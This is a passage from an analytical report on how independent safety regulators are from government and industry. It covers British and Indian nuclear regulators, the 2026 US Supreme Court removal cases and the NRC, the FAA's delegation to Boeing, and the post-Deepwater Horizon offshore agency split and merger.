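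ONR's other protections changed less. Its sponsor is the Department for Work and Pensions, which also sponsored HSE and has no nuclear programme to promote. Ministers can give ONR directions, but not on how to handle a particular case, except for national security reasons. As before, the companies it regulates pay nearly all of its costs through charges, which protects its budget from Treasury decisions more than from a slump in the industry.

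The inspectorate was already making decisions with serious consequences for the nuclear industry before it had separate legal personality. In February 2000 it published a damning report on British Nuclear Fuels, the state-owned company that ran Sellafield. Workers at the company had falsified quality checks on fuel for Japan. The chief executive resigned within weeks, and the government postponed its plan to sell a stake. In 2006 HSE prosecuted Sellafield's operator over a leak of radioactive liquid, and a court fined the operator £500,000.

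ONR's record has looked much the same since 2014. In 2018 EDF found more cracks than it expected in the graphite core of a reactor at Hunterston in Scotland, and ONR did not allow a restart until August 2020, when it accepted the company's safety case. In 2024 ONR successfully prosecuted Sellafield, which is still state-owned, for cybersecurity failures, and Sellafield was fined £332,500. The two fines were for different offences, so they are weak evidence of how strict anyone was. But if legal personality had greatly changed inspectors' willingness to confront operators, decisions before and after 2014 should differ, and it is hard to see a difference in these examples. Any benefit to recruitment is also hard to isolate, because inspectors' pay and the demand for engineers were changing anyway.

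### India: more than forty years without a statute

India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board had neither legal personality nor a law of its own. An official committee recommended a statutory board in 1981. The government instead created the board by executive order in 1983, under a clause that let it delegate powers to subordinate officials.

CAG's *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012), a report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, found that the board was "not a legal entity" but "merely a subordinate authority". The board failed all four of the IAEA criteria for independence that the auditors applied. Its chairman reported to a commission chaired by the secretary of the Department of Atomic Energy, which was responsible for nuclear power. The chairman's term was three years "or until further orders", so the government could end it early. The department also allocated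 the board's budget and wrote the safety rules. The maximum fine for breaking those rules was 500 rupees, about $9 at the time.

These arrangements were still in place in 2012, seven years after India ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety. According to CAG, the cabinet asked for new legislation to fix them in 2000, a cabinet committee approved a proposal in 2002, and ministries redrafted the bill until the government withdrew it from the cabinet in 2007. A bill introduced in 2011 never became law either.

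The auditors recommended a regulator "created in law", which requires a statute but not legal personality. Their list of good examples included France's ASN, which had a statute but no legal personality.

Even in this position, the board sometimes made demands that were expensive to meet. After part of a containment dome collapsed during construction at Kaiga in 1994, the board held up work until engineers had redesigned the dome. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald claims that the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation obeyed very expensive directives from the board without appealing, though it names none of them. The lack of appeals is weak evidence of the board's independence, because appeals went to the Atomic Energy Commission, the body to which the board itself reported. The government could also remove facilities from the board's oversight, as the Department of Atomic Energy did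 in 2000 with the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which works on both civil and military projects.

In December 2025 India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which gives the board statutory status and opens nuclear power to private companies. It went through both houses in two days, and no standing committee examined it, according to Down To Earth's *India's SHANTI Nuclear Bill triggers fears of safety, liability dilution*. The board can now suspend or cancel licences and impose penalties, according to Oak and Budhwar (2026) in *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*. They expect the Act to make the board more independent of the department, because legislation now defines and protects the board's powers. Companies can ask an expert council to review the board's decisions, then appeal to a tribunal and finally to the Supreme Court.

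The statute does less to address who controls the board. Down To Earth's *Atomic juncture* reports that the national government will control appointments, staffing and institutional support. It quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, who sees a conflict of interest because the board is "promoting nuclear expansion, licensing projects and underwriting liability". The claim about liability seems mistaken, because Oak and Budhwar describe a liability fund that the government, not the board, would establish. The concern about staffing is better founded, since another opinion article in the Deccan Herald, which welcomes the Act, acknowledges that the board has depended heavily on the Department of Atomic Energy for staff and must now show that it is independent in practice.

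One provision of the Act will test the board's independence fairly soon. The government can exempt a plant or technology from licensing or liability rules if the risk is "insignificant", which the Act does not define, but only with the board's approval. If the board refuses some of these requests, that will be stronger evidence of its independence than its new legal status is.

The Act has had little time to change anything. The president signed it on 20 December 2025, and World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Atomic Energy was still consulting on the detailed rules and regulations in August 2026. The auditors had complained in 2012 that the department wrote the rules for its own regulator. According to Financial Express' *From 8.78 GW to 100 GW*, private companies cannot apply for licences until the rules are final,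 so the board will not decide on their applications for some time.

### What five regulators can show

France and Japan show that a nuclear regulator can make decisions that hurt an operator or a government without having legal personality. Canada shows that legal personality is not enough to protect the person in charge of the regulator. The five cases can't show how much difference legal personality makes on average, because no two of them differ only in whether the regulator has it.

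The cases also differ in other large ways. Chalk River made medical isotopes that patients were waiting for and few other suppliers could provide, whereas Japan could replace the electricity from Tsuruga 2 with imported gas. A president serving at the cabinet's pleasure, as in Canada, might have struggled to hold up Flamanville, and Canada's president might have kept her job if she had had a fixed term like a French commissioner's. Japan's regulator began work the year after the Fukushima disaster had forced about 150,000 people from their homes, which made interfering with it politically dangerous. The government's campaign to extend reactors' lives suggests that this protection was fading by 2023.

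Ownership probably also matters. EDF, AECL and India's Nuclear Power Corporation were state-owned, so their governments had a financial interest in them as well as a policy interest, while Japan's utilities are mostly private. But state ownership alone does not explain the outcomes, because France's regulator was not among the most deferential. The most likely reasons are that its commissioners serve secure single terms and that it is legally free from instructions, though France's large corps of nuclear specialists and the parliamentarians who follow the subject closely may also have helped.

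The choice of decisions is also biased towards independence, because refusals make the news, while a licence that a regulator should have refused usually attracts attention only after an accident. The table therefore includes compromises and defeats too.

| Regulator | Legal form | Points of control | Observed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: ASN, then ASNR from 2025 | Independent authority inside the state, without legal personality | President and heads of parliament appoint; single six-year terms; no ministerial instructions; state budget | Shut Tricastin in 2017; forced weld repairs at Flamanville in 2019; accepted the flawed pressure vessel in 2018 |
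| Japan: NRA | External agency of the Environment Ministry, without legal personality | Prime minister appoints with parliament's consent; renewable terms; no-return rule for staff | Refused more time for anti-terrorism work in 2019; refused Tsuruga 2 in 2024; split 4 to 1 on ageing reactors in 2023 under an outside deadline |
| Canada: Nuclear Safety Commission | Body corporate and agent of the Crown | Members removable only for cause, but president serves at pleasure; cabinet can issue general directives | Insisted on a safety case for Chalk River in 2007; parliament overrode the licence and cabinet removed the president; still issued costly orders in 2021 |
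| Britain: ONR | Agency of HSE, itself a corporation, until 2014; public corporation since | Sponsored by a department that does not promote nuclear power; no directions on particular cases, national security aside; industry charges | Kept a Hunterston reactor shut until 2020; prosecuted state-owned Sellafield in 2024; similar conduct before 2014 |
| India: Atomic Energy Regulatory Board | Subordinate authority created by executive order in 1983; statutory status under the 2025 Act | Government controls appointments and staffing; the department allocated its budget in 2012 | Held up work at Kaiga after the 1994 collapse; lost oversight of the Bhabha centre in 2000; too early to judge under the new Act |

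## Can a government take a regulator's independence back?

The US government can take a regulator's independence back, and since 2025 it largely has. Most American regulatory commissions have no separate legal personality, and their independence from the president rested mainly on commissioners' protection from being removed without cause. President Trump began dismissing commissioners in early 2025 despite this protection. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids it for the Federal Trade Commission, and the Court's reasoning probably applies to most other commissions.

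### What *Humphrey's Executor* allowed

Congress first protected commissioners from dismissal in 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Supreme Court approved the practice in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). William Humphrey was a business-friendly FTC commissioner appointed by President Hoover. President Roosevelt fired him two years into a seven-year term, in a letter that gave no reason. But the FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

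Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In Humphrey's case it unanimously held that FTC commissioners were different because they exercised none of the president's executive power. It called their work "quasi-legislative" (filling in the details of a general law) and "quasi-judicial" (hearing cases and advising courts). Congress could therefore give a commission wide powers and still bar the president from replacing its members over decisions he disliked, and it went on to do this for dozens of agencies.

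The FTC of 1935 could already investigate companies, make rules and bring enforcement cases, so it is hard to believe it had no executive power. In 2026, the majority of justices thought the 1935 case rested on a fiction, while the dissenters thought the 1935 Court had known what the FTC did and approved its protection anyway.

The Court had already narrowed the precedent. In 2010 it rejected two layers of removal protection within one agency, and in 2020 it rejected such protection for an agency led by a single director.

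### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which treated *Humphrey's Executor* as binding. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

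Chief Justice Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president and tells him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Since a president cannot do this alone, Roberts reasoned that the president can answer to voters for his subordinates' work only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also relied on a 1789 debate in which the First Congress accepted that the president could remove the heads of the first government departments. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. Roberts saw all of this as executing the law, and concluded that the president must be able to remove the people who do it.

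Roberts added that making an agency independent of the president does not remove it from politics, because it tends to increase Congress's influence over the agency. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose overseers in Congress were impatient, provides some support for his view.

Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution has no provision for dismissing officials other than impeachment. Congress and presidents of both parties had created commissions with removal protection for 140 years. She also argued that the other safeguards depend on this protection. A limit on how many commissioners may come from one party does little if the president can fire everyone from the other party, and he can end a long fixed term early. The FTC was down to two members by the time of the ruling. The dissent is persuasive about these practical effects, whichever side has the better reading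 of 1789.

Even Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, saw a danger in the president also gaining control of the powers Congress had given the commissions to write rules and judge disputes. He wrote that a company that has offended the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but then face a hostile rule from a second and prosecution under a new offence created by a third. His remedy was for the courts to limit how much power Congress can delegate to agencies.

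The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar clauses elsewhere as "on precarious legal footing". The dissent names the energy, consumer product and nuclear commissions among those likely to lose their independence. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect civil servants or more junior officers. It also left open whether Congress can protect bodies that exercise no executive power, and suggested that an office which only investigates and informs Congress might be one. The dissent nevertheless considers the Chemical Safety Board at risk, although it investigates accidents and cannot fine anyone.

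Separate legal personality would probably not have protected the FTC's independence. The majority asked what power the agency exercises, and a corporation that writes binding rules and penalises firms exercises the same power as a commission that does so. The 2010 case on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, is good evidence for this. Congress had set the board up as a private nonprofit corporation, but the Court still struck down part of its members' protection against removal.

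### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court refused, by five votes to four, to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had fired her in August 2025 over allegations, not yet tested in court, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) notes that she was the first governor to be fired in the central bank's 111-year history.

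The majority ruled mainly on procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that judges may review the president's reasons for firing a governor, and that he must give the governor notice and a chance to respond before the firing. The government had not argued that the governors' protection from removal without cause was unconstitutional, but Justice Thomas did in dissent, and the majority chose to answer him.

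Before the ruling, it was unclear whether the answer would depend on the Federal Reserve's legal structure or its history. An unsigned Supreme Court order in May 2025 had mentioned both. According to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said* (2025), the order called the Federal Reserve "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" and placed it in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, the national banks of the early republic.

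The majority in *Cook* based its argument on history. The federal government owned part of the First Bank, but the bank's directors answered only to private shareholders. The majority took this as evidence that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the test was whether the Federal Reserve remains consistent with that principle. The modern Federal Reserve's partly private structure would have been a poor reason to protect Cook, because only the regional Reserve Banks have shareholders, and she sits on the Board of Governors, which is a federal agency.

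The exception for the Federal Reserve is hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in that case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, and Justice Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. Fear of the consequences probably influenced the exception, since Justice Kavanaugh wrote that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the world economy. A safety regulator will struggle to use the same exception. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to look for precedents from the founding era, and reactor licensing, for example, has none.

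### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission before 2025

When Congress separated nuclear safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power in 1975, it gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) five members with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could dismiss them only for the same reasons he could dismiss FTC commissioners. No president fired a member in the NRC's first fifty years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

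Presidents still had influence because they nominated the commissioners and could choose a new chair from among them at any time. Trump lawfully used his power to choose the chair in early 2025, when he replaced Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, with David Wright, a Republican.

The president's control over the NRC then grew quickly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | An executive order told most independent commissions to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review, and told officials to follow the president's and attorney general's reading of the law |
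| 22 May 2025 | The Supreme Court let Trump keep two members of other boards out of office while they sued |
| 23 May 2025 | A second order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide on new reactors within 18 months and reorganise its staff |
| 13 June 2025 | Trump fired Hanson, whose term ran until 2029 |
| 29 June 2026 | The Court decided *Slaughter* |

The NRC had therefore lost much of its independence a year before the Court ruled that the FTC's protection was invalid. The clause protecting Hanson was still in the statute when he was fired.

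Hanson learned of his dismissal from an email that gave no reason, whereas Canada's government gave Linda Keen notice and a chance to reply in 2008. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Behr (2025), in *White House fires NRC commissioner*, reported speculation that the White House wanted a much stronger role in regulating the safety of new reactors, which Trump considers essential for powering artificial intelligence.

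### Was the NRC too slow?

The government argues that excessive caution had choked the industry. According to the May 2025 order, only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Delay can also harm people, because a coal plant that runs while a reactor waits for its licence pollutes the air. Douglas Weaver, a commissioner who joined under Trump, argues that fifty years of technical progress may allow the NRC to relax some of its large safety margins. Trump was not alone in wanting faster licensing. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, with support from both parties, to make the NRC license reactors more efficiently.

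The critics' best reply is that the NRC did approve reactors. It licensed 14 large ones between 2012 and 2018, but companies finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Most of the others never got past planning because cheap gas and rising construction costs made them unattractive. Slow licensing may have added to those costs, but Vogtle's long delays came mainly during construction. The NRC was also getting faster. In May 2025, six days after Trump's order, it approved a small reactor design from NuScale after a review of less than two years.

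Whether the NRC was too slow is a separate question from whether the president should be able to fire its members, because Congress had shown that it could demand faster decisions by statute. Even the American Nuclear Society (2025), which wants more reactors, warned that the "arbitrary removal of commissioners" created uncertainty that could delay them. Gilardi's point about investors applies to reactors because they can take a decade to plan and build, and the next president will be able to fire commissioners too.

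### What has changed since the orders

The NRC had five members again by March 2026. Its new chairman, Ho Nieh, insists that the agency remains independent but says "independence does not mean isolation". According to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), he defined success for the agency as "shovels in the ground", meaning that construction has started on projects it has licensed. This is an odd measure for a safety regulator because every justified refusal to license a project counts as a failure.

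The NRC is rewriting a very broad range of its rules. A letter to Nieh of 18 September 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), counts 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. It singles out a July proposal on radiation. Current rules require plants to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits. The proposal would replace this duty with fixed thresholds and let some workers' doses be averaged over several years. Supporters of such changes argue that plants spend a lot of money avoiding tiny doses. The letter supports efficiency in general but questions whether the NRC has examined the combined effect of so many changes on safety.

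Another rule, which the NRC completed in October 2026, lets companies reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense departments. This could save significant time, but the Energy Department promotes nuclear power, and a regulator short of staff may come to rely on that department's judgment. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the NRC says it will still review every application independently.

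The inspection plans could matter more for reactors that are already running. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen (2026) described an internal NRC document that proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 per cent. The inspectors stationed permanently at each plant would stay. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

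In November 2026 the NRC also moved to limit its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that had questioned the reactor near Detroit in 1956. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer have to examine licence renewals and would lose its power to recommend new rules and get a reply within 90 days. The committee's chairman supports the change, which will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

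None of this proves that the NRC has approved anything unsafe. It recently extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027, so it can still lengthen a review when it chooses. It is also hard to tell how much of the change comes from the threat of dismissal, because the commissioners may agree with the orders and Congress wanted faster licensing too. But Hanson's dismissal showed all the commissioners that they could lose their jobs if they objected.

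### What protects a regulator that the president can fire

At-will removal leaves five other protections in place. At the NRC they have held unevenly:

| Protection | What it still does | How far it has held by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory duties | The NRC must still ensure adequate protection of the public | As a minimum: the president's order could shrink the expert committee but not abolish it |
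| Judicial review | Courts can strike down unlawful or poorly explained decisions | Largely untested, because the first major change to the reactor rules became final only in October |
| Published reasons | The NRC must normally publish draft rules and answer comments | Fairly well for the data rule, less well for inspections |
| Congressional funding | Congress can refuse cuts and demand explanations | Partly: the September letter asks for reasons and costs, but the House has passed a bill to write the cuts to the expert committee into law |
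| Professional staff | Civil service law still protects most employees from arbitrary dismissal | Badly, because many experienced people have left |

The statutory duty is vague. Weaver has correctly said that what adequate protection requires may change over time, but this means commissioners can lower the standard without breaking the law. Precise requirements have been harder to weaken. The expert committee, for example, will keep the reviews its statute requires but lose most of the others.

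Courts are better at stopping a bad rule than at making a regulator enforce the law. Judges rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce, so a company's neighbours would have trouble challenging a cut in inspections. Licences are hard to challenge too. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a licence for a nuclear waste store because the challengers had not been parties to the NRC's proceedings.

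The duty to give reasons has had some effect. The NRC received nearly 140 different comments on its data rule. After critics warned that the rule would weaken standards, the NRC added a section confirming that the safety requirements still applied. But the White House reviews significant drafts before the public sees them, and the NRC issued its rule on the expert committee through a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes.

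Staff losses may be the hardest damage to repair. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Bradley Crowell, a commissioner appointed by President Biden, told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its "most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. His public testimony shows that a commissioner can still speak up without removal protection. The remaining staff can also formally record their disagreements with the agency's documents, and the September letter includes a request to see those disagreements. But the government has moved tens of thousands of federal jobs into a category with weaker protection from dismissal, as Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*, and this could discourage such dissent.

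The Congressional Research Service suggests new safeguards that Congress could add, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act, or a supermajority vote that would need someone from the minority party. Their effect would depend on what happens if the commission does nothing. A reactor cannot open without a licence, so a supermajority rule would make a careless approval harder, but it would also make it harder to shut a dangerous plant. If an AI regulator's main power were to halt training that a company could otherwise begin freely, the same rule would mostly help the company.

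## Did separating safety from promotion end capture in aviation and offshore oil?

Separating safety from promotion did not free American aviation and offshore oil regulators from industry influence. In aviation, Congress rewrote the regulator's mission, but manufacturers' employees kept doing much of the safety checking. In offshore oil, the government split one agency into three, and in July 2026 it ordered two of them to merge again.

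### The FAA's duty to promote flying

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control. Congress created the agency in 1958 with a mandate to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. The FAA is now part of the Transportation Department and has no separate legal personality.

In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety, as Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to give the agency one primary mission, "safety and only safety". According to the Congressional Record, a senator behind the resulting bill promised that it would settle the question "once and for all".

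In the new law, the U.S. Congress made safety and security the highest priorities and deleted the word "promoting" from the FAA's goals, but it left "encouraging" in place and added a reference to new aviation technology. One section of the statute was still titled "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". The legislators who negotiated the final text said they meant only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

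The accident investigators mainly criticized the FAA for monitoring ValuJet's maintenance poorly and for declining, partly because of the cost, to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. These criticisms had little to do with the agency's mission statement. The FAA required both systems in 1998, though the crash probably influenced that decision more than the mission statement's new wording did.

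More practically, the same law adopted much of a Senate plan to keep the FAA inside the department but give its head the final say on most rules and the power to hire staff and sign contracts without the department's approval. The FAA therefore gained several of the freedoms that can come with legal personality, without becoming a corporation.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually, but under a programme it joined in 2009, Boeing chose and managed them itself.

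Boeing's certification plans for the 737 MAX listed the rules each part of the aircraft had to meet and the evidence Boeing would provide. The FAA decided which plans to handle itself. For the rest, Boeing engineers did the tests and calculations, and an authorised Boeing representative decided on the FAA's behalf whether the results complied. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

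Delegation has a serious practical defence. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. A manufacturer's engineers also know its aircraft better than anyone else, but they depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down in certain conditions to compensate for the effect of larger engines. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor failed, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

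The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, traced what Boeing's employees had known and how little of it reached the FAA:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew of this told the FAA |
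| 2013 | Staff agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative concurred | The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
| 2015–16 | Representatives raised concerns about the single sensor and repeated activation | The representative who raised concerns in 2016 did not tell the FAA |
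| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who agreed to remove it did not know about the redesign |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator sessions.

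The committee acknowledged that some of the representatives' omissions broke no FAA rule. The system was therefore also at fault, because it allowed a representative to lawfully withhold an important warning from the agency he represented. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

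### Captured or deceived?

In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff attribute the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". Their best evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff in 2020, 43 per cent of respondents said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49 per cent believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

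Deception and poor management, however, explain much of what went wrong with MCAS. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The FAA's offices also communicated badly with one another.

Congress shares some of the responsibility. For years it had urged the FAA to use delegation more fully, most recently in a law that President Trump signed 24 days before the first crash. Even after both crashes, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective.

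Managers' overruling of experts suggests capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but proving it would take more evidence about their reasons. The case against delegation doesn't depend on that proof, because Boeing could conceal what it knew more easily when the people who were supposed to represent the FAA worked for Boeing. Congress had deleted "promoting" from the statute in 1996, but that did not change who employed these representatives.

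### Delegation after the 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but tightened the rules:

- The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and provide an FAA adviser whom the employee can contact.
- Company managers who interfere with these employees can be fined.
- The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.
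- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.

The Act also required newly certified airliners to have modern crew alerting, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The House committee had criticised the FAA for accepting Boeing's argument that such a system would be impractical and too expensive on the MAX. When two later versions of the MAX were about to miss the Act's deadline in 2022, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

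The protections for Boeing's representatives were incomplete. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the 2020 Act reported that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions on pay and furloughs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's manufacturing and the FAA's ineffective surveillance of it. The Act had concentrated on how the FAA approves designs, so this accident is better evidence about factory inspections than about the new rules on delegation.

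The FAA had also taken back a separate task, issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. It began doing this itself for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. Earlier that year it had given Boeing a three-year renewal of its broader authority to do certification work. Unless the FAA withdraws this authority, Boeing employees will continue to act for the agency until mid-2028.

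### Three jobs in one oil agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department set up in 1982, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs. It was part of the department and had no separate legal personality. More drilling meant more income for the government, so a strict safety decision could delay money that another part of the agency expected to collect.

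The department's inspector general twice found misconduct at the agency. The first investigation, in 2008, found that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and taken drugs and had sex with employees of energy firms, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). The second, published in May 2010, found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there and reported no violations. Much of this conduct dated from before 2007.

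The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, before the second report appeared. The accident killed 11 people and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. In January 2011, a national commission appointed by President Obama blamed the blowout on management failures at BP and its contractors. It also found that the MMS had too little money and expertise to oversee deepwater drilling, and that the pursuit of revenue had come at the expense of safety. For example, federal rules did not require a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well is properly sealed. The crew ran one but misread the result.

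The commission wanted an independent safety agency inside the Interior Department, led by a director with technical expertise and a fixed term longer than a president's. The interior secretary had ordered the MMS split in May 2010, before the commission began work, although *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, credits the commission with it. The department moved revenue collection into a separate office that year. In October 2011 it divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled inspections. It did not give the safety bureau's director the fixed term the commission had wanted.

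### Carrigan's objection

Christopher Carrigan argues in *Structured to Fail?* (2017) that the agency's combined mandates explain less of its failure than critics claim, because it had already kept revenue collection largely separate from offshore safety. The worst misconduct in the 2008 report occurred in a revenue programme near Denver that sold oil and gas the government had received instead of cash. That misconduct does not explain why officials in the Gulf failed to regulate deepwater wells more strictly.

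Carrigan puts more weight on politics. Presidents and legislators wanted offshore production to grow, and the MMS did what they wanted. Obama had proposed opening new areas to drilling less than three weeks before the explosion. On this view, a separate safety bureau would face the same political demands.

Carrigan also argues that splitting an agency makes coordination harder. Before a company drills, somebody has to assess the geology, the environmental risk and the well design, and each assessment can affect the others. After 2011 the leasing bureau approved a company's exploration plan and the safety bureau approved its drilling permit. If the leasing bureau's geologists expected unusually high pressure, they had to tell engineers who were now in a separate bureau. Regulators with other duties scored worse on average in performance ratings from George W. Bush's White House, but Carrigan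 argues that the benefits of coordination can sometimes outweigh the harm of combining duties.

Carrigan is more persuasive than the commission on the Denver scandal, and events after the split support his argument about politics. The GAO reported in 2016 that restructuring the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019, when the Trump administration wanted more offshore production, the bureau relaxed parts of a well-control rule it had written three years earlier. The safety bureau was separate from the leasing bureau, but both answered to the same assistant secretary.

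The commission nevertheless had the better answer. If political pressure was the main cause, as Carrigan argues, a director with a fixed term would have had some protection from it. The government adopted the new structure without the fixed term, so the years after 2011 are a poor test of the commission's proposal. The safety improvements of that period are also weak evidence for the split, because Interior issued the first major new drilling rules in 2010, a year before the safety bureau existed.

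### Reunited in 2026

The two bureaus are now legally one. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced the plan in April 2026 and signed the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, on 10 July. It took effect immediately and gave the new agency all the powers of both bureaus. Revenue collection stays separate. The practical merger will take longer, because the agency's director has nine months to settle its structure and the old bureaus can keep working under their own authority in the meantime.

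The order justifies the merger partly by claiming that companies' operational failures, rather than the structure of the MMS, were the main root causes of Deepwater Horizon. The commission blamed the companies for the blowout itself, but companies operate the wells, so their mistakes will nearly always be the immediate cause of an accident. A safety regulator's job is to catch those mistakes, and the commission found that the MMS was badly prepared to do so.

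Interior's argument about duplication is better, and it resembles Carrigan's. The bureaus had separate managers and computer systems even though they shared offices in several cities. The offshore industry's trade association told AP that two overlapping agencies could cause inconsistencies and delays. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said people had discussed reunification since the split and that oil industry pressure did not cause the merger. Trump had attempted something similar in his first term, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Trump administration to reunite offshore drilling agencies split after Deepwater Horizon spill*.

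Even if the industry did not ask for the merger, the new agency will be under pressure to approve more drilling. According to the order, reunification will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. A recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska over the coming decades (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). Former investigators of offshore regulation have warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

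The agency may also have fewer people. Before the order, the administration proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Jared Huffman's office. The bureaus carried out about 12,000 inspections in 2025. If the number of inspectors also fell by 20 per cent, each remaining inspector would have to do a quarter more inspections to maintain that total.

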